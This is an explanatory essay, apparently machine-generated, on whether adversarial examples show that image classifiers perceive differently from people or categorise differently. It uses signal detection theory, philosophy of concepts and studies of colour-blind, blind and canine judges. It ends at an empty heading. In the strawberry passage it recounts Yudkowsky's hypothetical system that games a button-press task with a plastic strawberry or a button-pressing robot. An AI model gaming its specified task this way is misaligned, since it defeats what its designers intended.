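# Imperceptible features or different concepts: what adversarial examples show about how models perceive and categorise

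## What are adversarial examples, and why might they matter for telling an AI what to do?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake, often by changing an ordinary input too slightly for people to notice. In the most famous case, Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues at Google added a small amount of calculated noise to a photograph of a panda that a neural network had labelled correctly. People could see no difference, but the network now labelled the animal a gibbon with high confidence (Nature, 2024).

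Such failures have several possible explanations. The network may respond to patterns in the picture that people cannot see, much as a dog responds to smells that its owner cannot detect. Or it may sort pictures into categories that differ from human ones, so that its "panda" covers a different set of things from the English word. It may also be making a mistake. Which explanation is right matters for a long-standing idea in AI safety, that we could tell an AI system what to do by teaching it human concepts from examples.

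### Image classifiers and their failures

An image classifier takes a picture, represented as numbers, and returns a label from a fixed list. Researchers have done much of this work on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including cats, trucks and airplanes. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, green and blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers.

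Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network receives a picture and computes a probability for each class. A formula called the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the label that people gave the picture, and the training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. After many rounds, researchers test the network on pictures they kept out of training. Nobody writes down what a cat is, so the network ends up with whatever rule the adjustments produced. A high test score shows only that this rule usually gives the same labels as people do on pictures much like the training pictures.

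An attacker can use the same method to adjust the picture while keeping the parameters fixed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest change that would move a correctly classified picture to a label of their choice, and got a well-known network to label a range of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

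The size of a perturbation (the change added to make an adversarial example) does not alone explain why it fools a network. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced one small network's accuracy to zero with an average distortion of 0.058, while random noise of 0.1 caused the same network no errors. The altered digits also fooled other networks, though less often, including some trained on entirely different examples. This is hard to explain if each network just has its own random glitches, and it later encouraged the proposal that perturbations exploit real but fragile signals in the data, which researchers call non-robust features.

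Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation for why tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. They considered a model that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who raises each input with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε, and lowers each input with a negative weight by the same amount, shifts the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift can be large because n is large. For a CIFAR-10 picture and an ε of 8/255, it is about 96m, the same as moving 96 typical values across their whole range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like this simple model to share its weakness. Their attack computes whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, then moves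 every value by ε in that direction.

That figure of 8/255 is the most common limit on perturbations for CIFAR-10, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the limit lets each value change by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values in an image can change at once, each in its own direction. With 17 options for each value, a single photograph has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Because researchers can't check them all, they run a battery of strong attacks and measure the share of pictures that the network still gets right, called robust accuracy. This is an upper estimate, because a better attack might succeed where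 these failed.

The limit on a perturbation's size is also only a stand-in for what people can see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered pictures that their best network had misclassified, and the people misclassified many of them too. A perturbation can therefore stay within the limit and still make a picture hard for people to recognise, and then it isn't clear that the network made an error.

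### Adversarial training

The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from worst-case perturbed pictures in place of, or alongside, the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits and cut the error rate under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual form:

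$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here x is a picture, y its label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss and S the set of permitted perturbations. The inner part is a search for the perturbation δ that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to keep the average loss low even in this worst case. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner search with seven small steps per picture, then trained the network on the perturbed pictures.

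In adversarial training, the altered picture keeps the label of the original, and no one checks whether that label still fits. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as a labeller that copies labels from nearby points. The method therefore trains the network to ignore small changes, whether or not they carry information about the class.

Adversarial training makes models more resistant to attack, but only partly, and it lowers their accuracy on unaltered pictures. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% on unaltered pictures after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under the harshest attack they reported. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit. The most robust scored 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model scored 99.5%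 on unaltered pictures. Ordinary models have little or no resistance to attack. Salvatore and colleagues tested one whose accuracy fell from 94.78% to zero.

### Teaching a task through labelled cases

People can recognise a smile or a strawberry far more easily than they can define one, so specifying an AI system's task by example is appealing. People label cases, the system learns a category from the labels, and the designers then state the task in terms of that category. This approach is called concept-based specification, and worries about it predate the research on adversarial examples.

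Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, set out the worry in his essay *Magical Categories*. The essay criticises a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to have machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and to build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Suppose the training pictures show smiles on one side and frowns, cats, boats and cars on the other. None of them shows a molecular smiley face, so a category that includes molecular smiley faces fits the labels as well as one that excludes them. Which category the machine learns therefore depends on how it generalises.

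Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions more accurately than people do and would not be fooled by tiny pictures of smiles. Yudkowsky answered that telling things apart is easy, but grouping them as people want is a different problem, which perception alone cannot solve, however accurate it is. A computer can tell any two image files apart by comparing their numbers, but that comparison doesn't determine which of them shows a smile.

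Yudkowsky supported the point with a story that may never have happened. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly. The Pentagon finds it useless, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the network has learned to recognise the weather. The clouds were visible to humans, and the researchers could have noticed them if they had thought to look.

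The strawberry comes from a later piece, Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016). The task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of a webcam. One person places various objects there, and a second presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The intended category is strawberries on the pedestal, but the button presses may fit other categories just as well, such as "things from strawberry farms", "things that make the second person believe there is a strawberry" or "anything that gets the button pressed". A system that had learned one of the last two could use a convincing plastic strawberry, or a small robot that runs over to the button. Yudkowsky added that these unwanted categories may fit the labels better than the intended one. For example, if the second person presses the button for a scarf by mistake, the scarf still fits "anything that gets the button pressed",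 even though it isn't a strawberry.

Both examples were thought experiments. Adversarial examples seemed to supply the missing evidence from real systems that had learned from labelled pictures and scored well on tests. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that it matters if people believe they have taught a machine to recognise birds when it has in fact learned "a squiggly alien set" of images. According to this argument, if the category is wrong, every instruction that relies on it is wrong too.

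Some people now find the older worry less pressing. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses a debate over whether GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, should make people more optimistic, since it seemed to follow human directions and respect moral constraints fairly well. But good behaviour on ordinary requests is weak evidence of good behaviour on unusual ones, and the image classifiers failed on unusual inputs.

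### How early readers understood the failures

On 13 November 2014 the statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper by Szegedy and colleagues to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. Shalizi published the slides in 2019 as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. They include the inference, labelled as speculative, that the "human perceptual feature space is very different from the network's feature space", because the networks can distinguish an adversarial example from the original and people cannot. On this reading, people and networks differ in what they pick up from the picture.

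A month later, Goodfellow and colleagues took the opposite view. They wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared what the classifiers had learned to a Potemkin village, because it works on natural pictures but fails on pictures that would almost never occur naturally. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues made a milder version of this claim, writing that models were failing to learn the underlying concepts "in a robust manner".

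These two readings rest on nearly the same observation, which doesn't show which one is right. If a network tracks a faint pattern that usually accompanies pandas, an attacker can fool it by reversing the pattern, even if a person who could see the pattern would agree with the network about pandas. An attacker can get the same result if the network has learned a category with strange boundaries, by altering a picture so that it crosses one of those boundaries.

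Early readers did not keep the two ideas apart either. Shalizi's notes also cover a second paper, on artificially evolved images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people but that networks labelled as familiar objects with near certainty. Shalizi concluded from the two papers that people and networks draw the boundaries between classes in completely different ways, which is a claim about categories. Shalizi also suggested a third idea. Training pictures are sparse among all possible pictures, and ordinary training does nothing to make a network behave sensibly in the wide gaps around them. Adversarial examples would then be ordinary errors on pictures that training never prepared the network to classify.

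The vocabulary is still unsettled. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for AI alignment and describe the trouble as misalignment "at the level of perception". But they measure the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, such as "cat". This is closer to measuring what the network counts as a cat than what it can detect.

In 2026 the computer scientist David Krueger published a post on the forum LessWrong giving reasons to distrust AI systems even when they behave in ways that would make us trust a person. One reason was that they seem to have "alien concepts", and he cited their vulnerability to adversarial inputs as the main evidence. A commenter questioned this, writing that the failures might instead be "better explained by differences in sensory processing architectures". The commenter thought that a sensory difference might be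 fixable and was less likely to lead to misbehaviour, whereas a mismatch of concepts could be severe and perhaps impossible to repair. Krueger called this a good point and said he knew of no research "asking this question as phrased".

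## How does sensing a hidden signal differ from sorting things differently?

The exchange between Krueger and the commenter centred on a contrast between the senses and concepts. A simple model makes this more exact. In it, a sensor turns a thing in the world into evidence, and a rule turns that evidence into a label. If two judges reliably label the same thing differently, they have different sensors, different rules, or both.

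Suppose a woman lives with her son and a dog, and the family's gloves are mixed in a heap with gloves from other homes. The gloves all look much alike. The dog has learned to fetch the woman's gloves by smell. A neighbour tries to pick out the same gloves by how worn they look, and often gets it wrong. A cleaner picks out all the family's gloves, including the son's.

The dog and the neighbour differ in perception, because they are looking for the same gloves with different evidence. The neighbour and the cleaner differ in how they categorise, because they have the same kind of eyes and would still disagree about the son's gloves even if every glove had its owner's name sewn inside. Someone who saw only the answers could easily confuse the two kinds of difference, because the neighbour and the cleaner may both hold up one of the son's gloves.

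### Weak evidence and low thresholds

A judge may give wrong answers because the evidence is weak or because the judge says yes too readily. Psychologists have a standard method for separating these two reasons, called signal detection theory, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out its formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. In the simplest version, the judge examines one glove at a time and says whether it is the woman's. The hit rate H is the share of her gloves that get a yes. The false-alarm rate F is the share of other people's gloves that get a yes.

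The theory assumes that each glove gives the judge some amount of evidence, such as how strongly it smells of the woman. Her gloves give more on average, but the amounts vary, so her gloves and everyone else's form two overlapping bell curves. The judge says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Two numbers then describe the judge:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

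The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(95%) is about 1.64. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the judge can't tell her gloves from the others at all. The value c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means the judge leans towards yes.

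Here are invented results for the dog and for the neighbour on two different days:

| Judge | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 0 |
| Neighbour, careful | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Neighbour, lenient | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

On the lenient day the neighbour finds more of the woman's gloves, but only by accepting more of everyone else's. The neighbour's ability to tell her gloves from the others hasn't changed. We can check this by presenting two gloves at a time, exactly one of them hers, and asking which is hers. The judge needs no threshold, only to pick the glove with more evidence that it is hers. The theory predicts that the dog would be right 99% of the time and the neighbour 76%, on either day.

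Confusing a change of threshold with a change of sensitivity has caused trouble in practice. In 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, people found this disturbing and mysterious until researchers discovered that differences in threshold partly caused it. Radiologists were then told to examine every image with a low threshold first, then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

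A shifted threshold is also different from a shifted category. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they distinguished guilty from innocent defendants. A juror who convicts on less evidence still has the same idea of what guilt is. Likewise, the lenient and careful neighbours have the same idea of which gloves belong to the woman, but the lenient one is more willing to guess.

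The difference shows when the evidence improves. At a d′ of 1, the careful and lenient thresholds give different answers on 19% of other people's gloves, even when applied to the same evidence. If better evidence raises d′ to 8 and the thresholds stay half a standard deviation apart, they give different answers on only about one in 5,000. The disagreement with the cleaner doesn't shrink, because better evidence about who owns each glove would make the cleaner more certain to pick out the son's.

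The two measures alone can't reveal a categorical difference, though. Suppose that half of the other people's gloves belong to the son, and that the cleaner says yes to 84% of the woman's gloves, 84% of the son's and 16% of the strangers'. If we score these answers as attempts to find the woman's gloves, the hit rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate is 50%, which gives the cleaner the same d′ and c as the lenient neighbour. If we score them as attempts to find the household's gloves, the cleaner's d′ doubles to 2.0. We have to choose a category before we can compute either measure, because the category determines which answers are correct.

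The measure d′ is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal standard deviations particularly suspect and note that yes-or-no answers can't test it. Witt, Taylor and colleagues argued in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that a shift in c need not come from the judge's threshold. If someone left the woman's scarf on the heap overnight, every glove would smell a little more of her. The dog would say yes more often, and c would fall while d′ stayed the same, even though the evidence had changed, not the threshold.

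### Evidence that a glove is hers, and what makes it hers

Breaking down the errors by type doesn't always show whether two people are trying to find different things. The cleaner's false alarms fall mostly on the son's gloves, while the lenient neighbour's might fall equally on the son's and the strangers'. But if the neighbour starts to look for dog hairs, a good clue that a glove comes from the woman's home, the neighbour's errors will also fall mostly on the son's gloves, even though the neighbour is still trying to find only the woman's own.

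With several kinds of evidence, the threshold becomes a boundary. *Statistical Decision Theory*, by Ashby and Wenger, covers this extension of signal detection theory, known as general recognition theory. If we measure both the woman's scent and the number of dog hairs, each glove becomes a point on a map, and a simple rule is a line dividing yes from no. A more lenient judge shifts the line without turning it. A judge who sorts by household may draw it at a different angle, because dog hairs matter more. But a judge who is looking for the woman's gloves may also do this if they have a poor nose and must rely mostly on dog hairs. The boundary therefore shows how a judge uses the evidence, but not what the judge is trying to find out.

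A glove is the woman's, roughly, if she bought it or someone gave it to her. Its smell is only evidence of this and can mislead. Her new pair, still in its wrapping, doesn't smell of her, but a pair she borrowed for a week does.

A real dog probably doesn't think about who bought what. It may simply sort gloves by whether they smell of the woman, in which case the smell is what makes a glove the right kind, rather than evidence of something further. A dog that used smell as a clue to ownership would fetch the same gloves from most heaps. The two dogs would differ over the borrowed pair if the second dog could find out that the pair was borrowed.

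The philosopher Jerry Fodor describes a similar case in *Having Concepts*. If all dogs bark and nothing else does, a person who has only the concept of a barker can separate dogs from everything else perfectly. To find out which concept the person is using, we have to ask how they would sort a dog that didn't bark, or a barking thing that wasn't a dog. Fodor thought even this was not enough. Every possible triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, and every such figure is a triangle, yet a person might sort by counting angles without ever thinking about sides. The definition used here identifies a concept by what it includes and excludes across actual and possible cases, so it treats these as one concept. That loses a distinction that matters to Fodor, but the two ways of sorting would give the same result for every possible figure.

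The distinction between evidence and membership changes how we should describe a fooled classifier. If the network that tracks a faint pattern in pictures of pandas uses that pattern as evidence of a panda, an attacker who reverses it has planted false evidence. If the pattern instead determines which pictures belong to the network's category, the altered picture has left that category, and the network's answer is wrong only by human standards.

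### One concept, many means of recognition

In *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1998) gave a detailed account of how two judges could use quite different evidence and still have the same thing in mind. It covers concepts of individuals, such as one's mother, of stuffs, such as milk, and of what Millikan calls real kinds, such as mice. Members of a real kind resemble one another for some underlying reason, so a person who learns something about one mouse can expect it to hold for others. Millikan argued that having such a concept means being able to recognise the same thing again and store up information about it. People recognise members of their family by face, voice, footsteps and handwriting, though any of these can fail and none defines who the person is.

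It follows, according to Millikan, that the things a person is inclined to call by a name don't determine what the name covers. Two-year-olds often call lions and tigers "kitty", and the linguist George Lakoff took this to show that they have different categories from adults. Millikan asked how Lakoff could know that the children didn't just think lions were kitties that had grown big. When Millikan's mother was three, her father came back one evening without his beard, and she was sure he was Uncle Albert. She had mistaken one man for another, rather than formed a category that included both.

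On this account, a concept is about whatever the thinker has been tracking and gathering information about. A zoology student who dissects a frog called Kermit may be learning about Kermit or about frogs, depending on where the student later applies the lesson. This suggests a way to tell the neighbour from the cleaner. If both learn that the owner of one of the chosen gloves is allergic to wool, the neighbour will expect the owner of all the chosen gloves to have the allergy, while the cleaner has no reason to expect it of everyone in the household.

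*Different structures for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, a 1998 commentary, disputes the view that concepts of individuals and of kinds work alike, objecting that even infants appreciate the difference between an individual and a kind. This objection concerns how the mind organises these concepts, so it does not refute the more modest claim that a person can recognise one thing in several ways.

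Millikan (2025) goes further in *Unicepts*, proposing to replace shared concepts, for many purposes, with "unicepts". Each unicept belongs to one person and refers to whatever that person has been collecting information about. One example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but wrote about clouds, the sound of a trumpet and the colour red. Millikan concludes that people can think of the same thing in quite different ways. On this view, we should ask whether the dog and the neighbour are keeping track of the same thing, which is possible however little their evidence overlaps.

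Some philosophers have tied concepts more closely to recognition. According to Fodor, the dominant view in the twentieth century was that having a concept consists partly in being able to tell the things it covers from the things it doesn't. If a concept also depended on how someone recognises those things, a judge with a different sense would automatically have a different concept, and perceptual differences could no longer be distinguished from categorical ones.

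Fodor's main objection was that abilities to recognise things don't combine the way concepts do. Anyone who can think about blue birds and about flying at night can think about a blue bird that flies at night. But people recognise blue things best in daylight and things that fly at night best at night, so being good at both doesn't make anyone good at spotting blue birds that fly at night. Recanati (2002), in *The Fodorian Fallacy*, replied that the objection proves less than Fodor thought. Having the concept of a water tank may require the concept of water, and with it an ability to recognise water, without requiring an ability to recognise water tanks. *The notion of a recognitional concept and other confusions* (2010) argued that philosophers should give up the idea of a recognitional concept, but that Fodor's attacks on it fail.

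The distinction still holds on Recanati's version, because an ability to recognise water is defined by what it picks out, and a person can have that ability through sight, taste or touch. The distinction would disappear only on a stricter view, on which each means of recognition brings its own concept. That view would also imply that Keller and her readers could never disagree about clouds, because they would be talking about different things.

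Millikan's account also has a weakness when we apply it to a neural network. It allows a network to sort pictures very strangely and still count as having the concept of a cat and applying it badly. Whether the network has that concept depends on what it has been tracking, and its training data was shaped by cats, but also by photographers' habits and the people who wrote the labels. Millikan calls a concept equivocal when it isn't definite which of several related things it was tracking, as with the concept of weight before physicists distinguished weight from mass. A network's "cat" may be equivocal in this way, and if so, it has no single correct extension to determine which of the network's answers are mistakes.

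### Where does the sensor end in a neural network?

The dog's nose is a physical organ, so we can at least point to where its sensing starts, but a neural network has no such organ. Training adjusts all its layers together, and no one designates some as the sensor and the rest as the sorting rule, so we can choose where to divide the two.

Where we draw the line between a network's sensor and its rule determines which of the two we hold responsible when two networks disagree, though the networks and their answers stay the same. If we draw the line right after the picture enters, the sensor delivers the raw pixel values. Two networks that receive the same file then have the same evidence, so every disagreement between them comes from the rule. If we draw it just before the last step, where the network picks the class with the highest score, the sensor delivers the scores. Both networks then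 have the same rule, so every disagreement comes from the sensor.

Fixing the place of the line doesn't entirely solve the problem. Write S for the sensor and R for the rule, so that the label for a picture x is R(S(x)). For any reversible way of recoding the evidence, T, we can define a new sensor and a new rule:

$$S'(x) = T(S(x)), \qquad R'(e) = R(T^{-1}(e)), \qquad R'(S'(x)) = R(S(x))$$

The new pair gives the same label as the old one for every possible picture. In the simplest case, T adds half a unit to every reading, and the new rule raises the threshold by half a unit. This is close to the problem Witt and colleagues identified, because the labels alone can't show whether the readings or the threshold moved.

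Human vision has a milder form of the same difficulty. Some of the pattern in a perturbed picture may reach the retina but get lost later, in the brain. Whether we say that the person didn't receive the evidence or didn't use it depends on where we think seeing stops. A better test would compare judges as wholes, without classifying their parts as sensor or rule.

### Two tests

One such test is to give both judges the same good evidence and see whether they agree. If we gave the neighbour a meter that responds to the woman's scent, the neighbour should, after some practice, choose much the same gloves as the dog. If we gave the cleaner the same meter and another for the son's scent, the cleaner would still pick out both the woman's gloves and the son's.

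The shared evidence has to be strong, since judges with different thresholds can disagree when it is weak, and it has to come in a form the judge can use. Someone given a printed list of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture has all the information the network has, but could hardly do anything with it. Researchers could instead enlarge a faint pattern until people can see it, but they would then have chosen which pattern matters. Too much help would also give away the answer. If the meter displayed only "hers" or "not hers", the neighbour could match the dog by reading the display, and we would learn nothing about the neighbour's category from their agreement.

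Disagreement that survives this test isn't necessarily categorical, because a judge can also make a plain error. A neighbour who reads the meter upside down has the right evidence and the right category, and still picks the wrong gloves. The other test is for such cases. It asks whether the judge treats an answer as a mistake when better evidence arrives. Suppose that each judge has chosen one of the son's gloves, and we then show them the son's name sewn inside it:

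| Judge | With the scent meter | On seeing the son's name |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour going by eye | Agrees with the dog | Withdraws the answer |
| Neighbour who misreads the meter | Still disagrees | Withdraws the answer |
| Cleaner | Still disagrees | Keeps the answer |

The test would also have helped with the child who mistook her father for Uncle Albert. If she took it back when she heard her father's voice, that would be good evidence that she had the right two men in mind all along. But the neighbour may change an answer for other reasons, such as wanting to please whoever is asking or having decided to sort gloves in a new way. To check for a wish to please, we could sometimes offer a false correction, such as a name tape that someone has obviously just sewn in, and see whether the neighbour accepts that too.

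A deeper problem is that what counts as better evidence depends on the category. A name tape is excellent evidence of who owns a glove but irrelevant to whether the glove smells of the woman, so a dog that sorts by smell makes no mistake by ignoring the tape. Experimenters can offer several kinds of evidence and see which ones change the judge's answers, but they need some guess about what the judge is looking for to choose which kinds to offer. Fodor raised a related objection to defining concepts through sorting. He argued that sorting shows that a person has a concept only if they sort according to that concept, so the definition assumes what it should explain.

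The tests also cover only the cases that someone tries. If the son moves away and takes his gloves with him, all the household's gloves are the woman's, so the neighbour and the cleaner will agree about all of them. They would still be using different categories, and would disagree again when he came back to visit. A network and the people who labelled its training data could likewise agree on any number of ordinary pictures and still use different categories.

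The test of withdrawing an answer is especially hard to apply to an ordinary image classifier, which gives each picture a single label. It may label a sharper photograph of the same animal differently, but it doesn't use the new photograph to revise its earlier answer. Retraining it on corrected labels will change its later answers, but this could either fix an error in a network that already had the right category or give a new category to a network that had the wrong one. We couldn't tell from the improved score which had happened.

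## Do the two differences come apart in people and animals?

Like the invented neighbour and cleaner, real people differ in their senses and in their categories, and either difference can occur largely without the other. People with red-green colour blindness see fewer colours than most people, yet they use colour words in much the same way. Russian and English speakers have the same kind of eyes, but Russian divides what English calls blue into two basic colours.

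### Colour blindness

Most people tell colours apart by comparing the responses of three types of light-sensitive cell in the eye, called cones. About 2% of men have only two working types and confuse some reds with some greens, according to *How Do Things Look to the Color-Blind?* (Byrne and Hilbert, 2010). Protanopes lack the long-wavelength type, and deuteranopes lack the medium-wavelength type. If an experimenter adds deep red light to a green light, a protanope can't tell the mixture from the original, because the red hardly affects the remaining cones.

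*Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (Shepard and Cooper, 1992) reports a study in which people ranked all 36 pairs of nine colours by similarity. The rankings were used to draw a map with similar colours close together. When colour-blind people were given only the names, their map was the same colour circle as that of people with normal vision. When they saw the colours themselves, the circle flattened, bringing red and green close together. Jameson and Hurvich had reported a similar gap between colour names and colour appearance in 1978. But people can learn from conversation alone that red is closer to orange than to green, and knowing how categories are related is different from sorting things into them.

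Moreira, Lillo and Álvaro (2021), in *"Red-Green" or "Brown-Green" Dichromats?*, examined how colour-blind people sort colours into categories. Eight protanopes and nine deuteranopes looked at 102 coloured samples and pointed to every one they would call red, then every one they would call green, and so on through the 11 basic colour terms of Spanish. Of the samples that protanopes chose as red, people with normal vision called 58% red, 28% brown and fewer than 3% green. The colour-blind participants had considerable difficulty with only 13 of the 55 possible pairs of colour terms.

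They did this using different evidence. Ordinary coloured surfaces differ in lightness and saturation as well as hue. For instance, the best example of yellow is lighter and more vivid than almost anything else. Moreira and colleagues also describe a model that predicts colour-blind naming better when it includes a weak remaining red-green signal. On a standard test with pure coloured lights, which removes most of these clues, the same participants accepted every mixture of red and green as a match for yellow.

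Colour-blind people's remaining disagreements with other people look like mistakes, and they seem to know it. Moreira and colleagues asked another 31 colour-blind people how often they would use "green", for example, for something that others call brown. Their estimates closely matched the first group's actual confusions, although they overestimated how often they would confuse the hardest pairs and missed some confusions involving black and white. This resembles the neighbour who withdraws an answer on seeing the name tape, and suggests that colour-blind people apply the same categories as everyone else but with poorer evidence.

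In *Perception of color emotions for single colors in red-green defective observers*, most people with normal vision called cyan samples blue, while more than half of those with a red-green deficiency called all but the darkest ones green. Someone who saw only these labels could conclude that people with the deficiency had a broader category of green.

### What people born blind know about appearance

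Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, Kim and colleagues counted how many people in each group put the two in the same pile, then correlated the counts between the groups. A correlation of 1 means the two groups ranked the pairs identically, and 0 means no relation.

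| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Many of the blind participants' errors came from reasonable inferences about the kind of animal. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Such inferences sometimes made blind people more accurate than sighted people. Over half correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted people said skin. We can say that one group was right about sharks and the other wrong only because both were talking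 about the same animals.

Kim and colleagues did not directly test whether blind and sighted people divide animals into the same kinds. Some evidence also suggests that blindness affects how people organise what they know within a category. According to *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people differ more about how similar two birds are, such as a crow and a dove, than about how similar two places are. They could still fully agree about which animals are birds.

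A more serious doubt is whether blind people have learned the categories or only which words go together. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan showed in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that simple algorithms that learn about words by predicting the words around them partly reproduce the answers of both blind and sighted people. Kim and colleagues replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019) that the two groups agreed more with each other than with such an algorithm, which made errors no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish.

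Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis pointed out in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (2019) that everyday speech is a poor guide to colour, because people seldom mention what is obvious. For 23 of the 30 animals they checked in a large collection of subtitles, the colour that appeared most often with the animal's name was not its typical colour. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "grey elephant". So blind people might be learning from descriptions after all, but misleading ones. Kim and colleagues replied in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* (2019) that blind participants still named typical colours more often than untypical ones, so they were not simply repeating the most common phrase.

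Later experiments used questions that people can hardly answer by remembering a description. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) reports that blind people were less likely to know the colour of a particular object, but agreed with sighted people that two strawberries are more likely to match in colour than two cars. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects would have. Both groups expected more colours in a book of fairy tales than in an instruction manual, and one blind participant explained that colours catch a child's attention. Blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. A version of GPT-4 trained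 only on text reached 0.50 with both blind and sighted people, so a good deal of this knowledge can be learned from language alone. But a person who can work out the colours of an unfamiliar object from its purpose knows more than which words go together.

### Dogs and the smell of disease

Dogs can detect odours that people miss. In *Dogs demonstrate the existence of an epileptic seizure odour in humans*, five dogs each had nine attempts to find which of seven cans held the odour of a seizure. Three dogs were right every time. The other two found the right can in 67% of trials and correctly passed over 95% of the other cans. Medical researchers call these percentages sensitivity and specificity, where sensitivity means the hit rate, not d′.

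Other results are weaker. *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings* reports a double-blind test with faecal samples from deer. Each of the three dogs detected two of five infected samples (a sensitivity of 40%), with a specificity between 90% and 95%. These figures give a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.8, which means that the signal was faint and the dogs' threshold for responding was strict.

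Dogs trained to smell disease have a better sense of smell than people, but they may also learn a different category from the one their trainer intended. *The Promise of Disease Detection Dogs in Pandemic Response* describes work by Guest and colleagues with dogs trained on urine from men with prostate cancer. On samples prepared for the study, average sensitivity was 93.5% and specificity 87.9%. On hospital samples, specificity fell to 67.3%, because the dogs had learned to distinguish two ways of preparing the urine. *Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection dogs* describes another double-blind trial, in which two dogs could separate cancer samples from the others when they might have smelled those samples before. On new samples, one of the dogs picked out 25% of those with cancer and 25% of those without, which is no better than guessing.

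The dogs trained by Guest and colleagues were in much the same position as the network in Yudkowsky's story about tanks. Their sense of smell was good enough to detect a difference in how the samples had been prepared. That difference matched the labels during training, so the dogs learned to sort the samples by it instead of by cancer.

### What a dog expects to find

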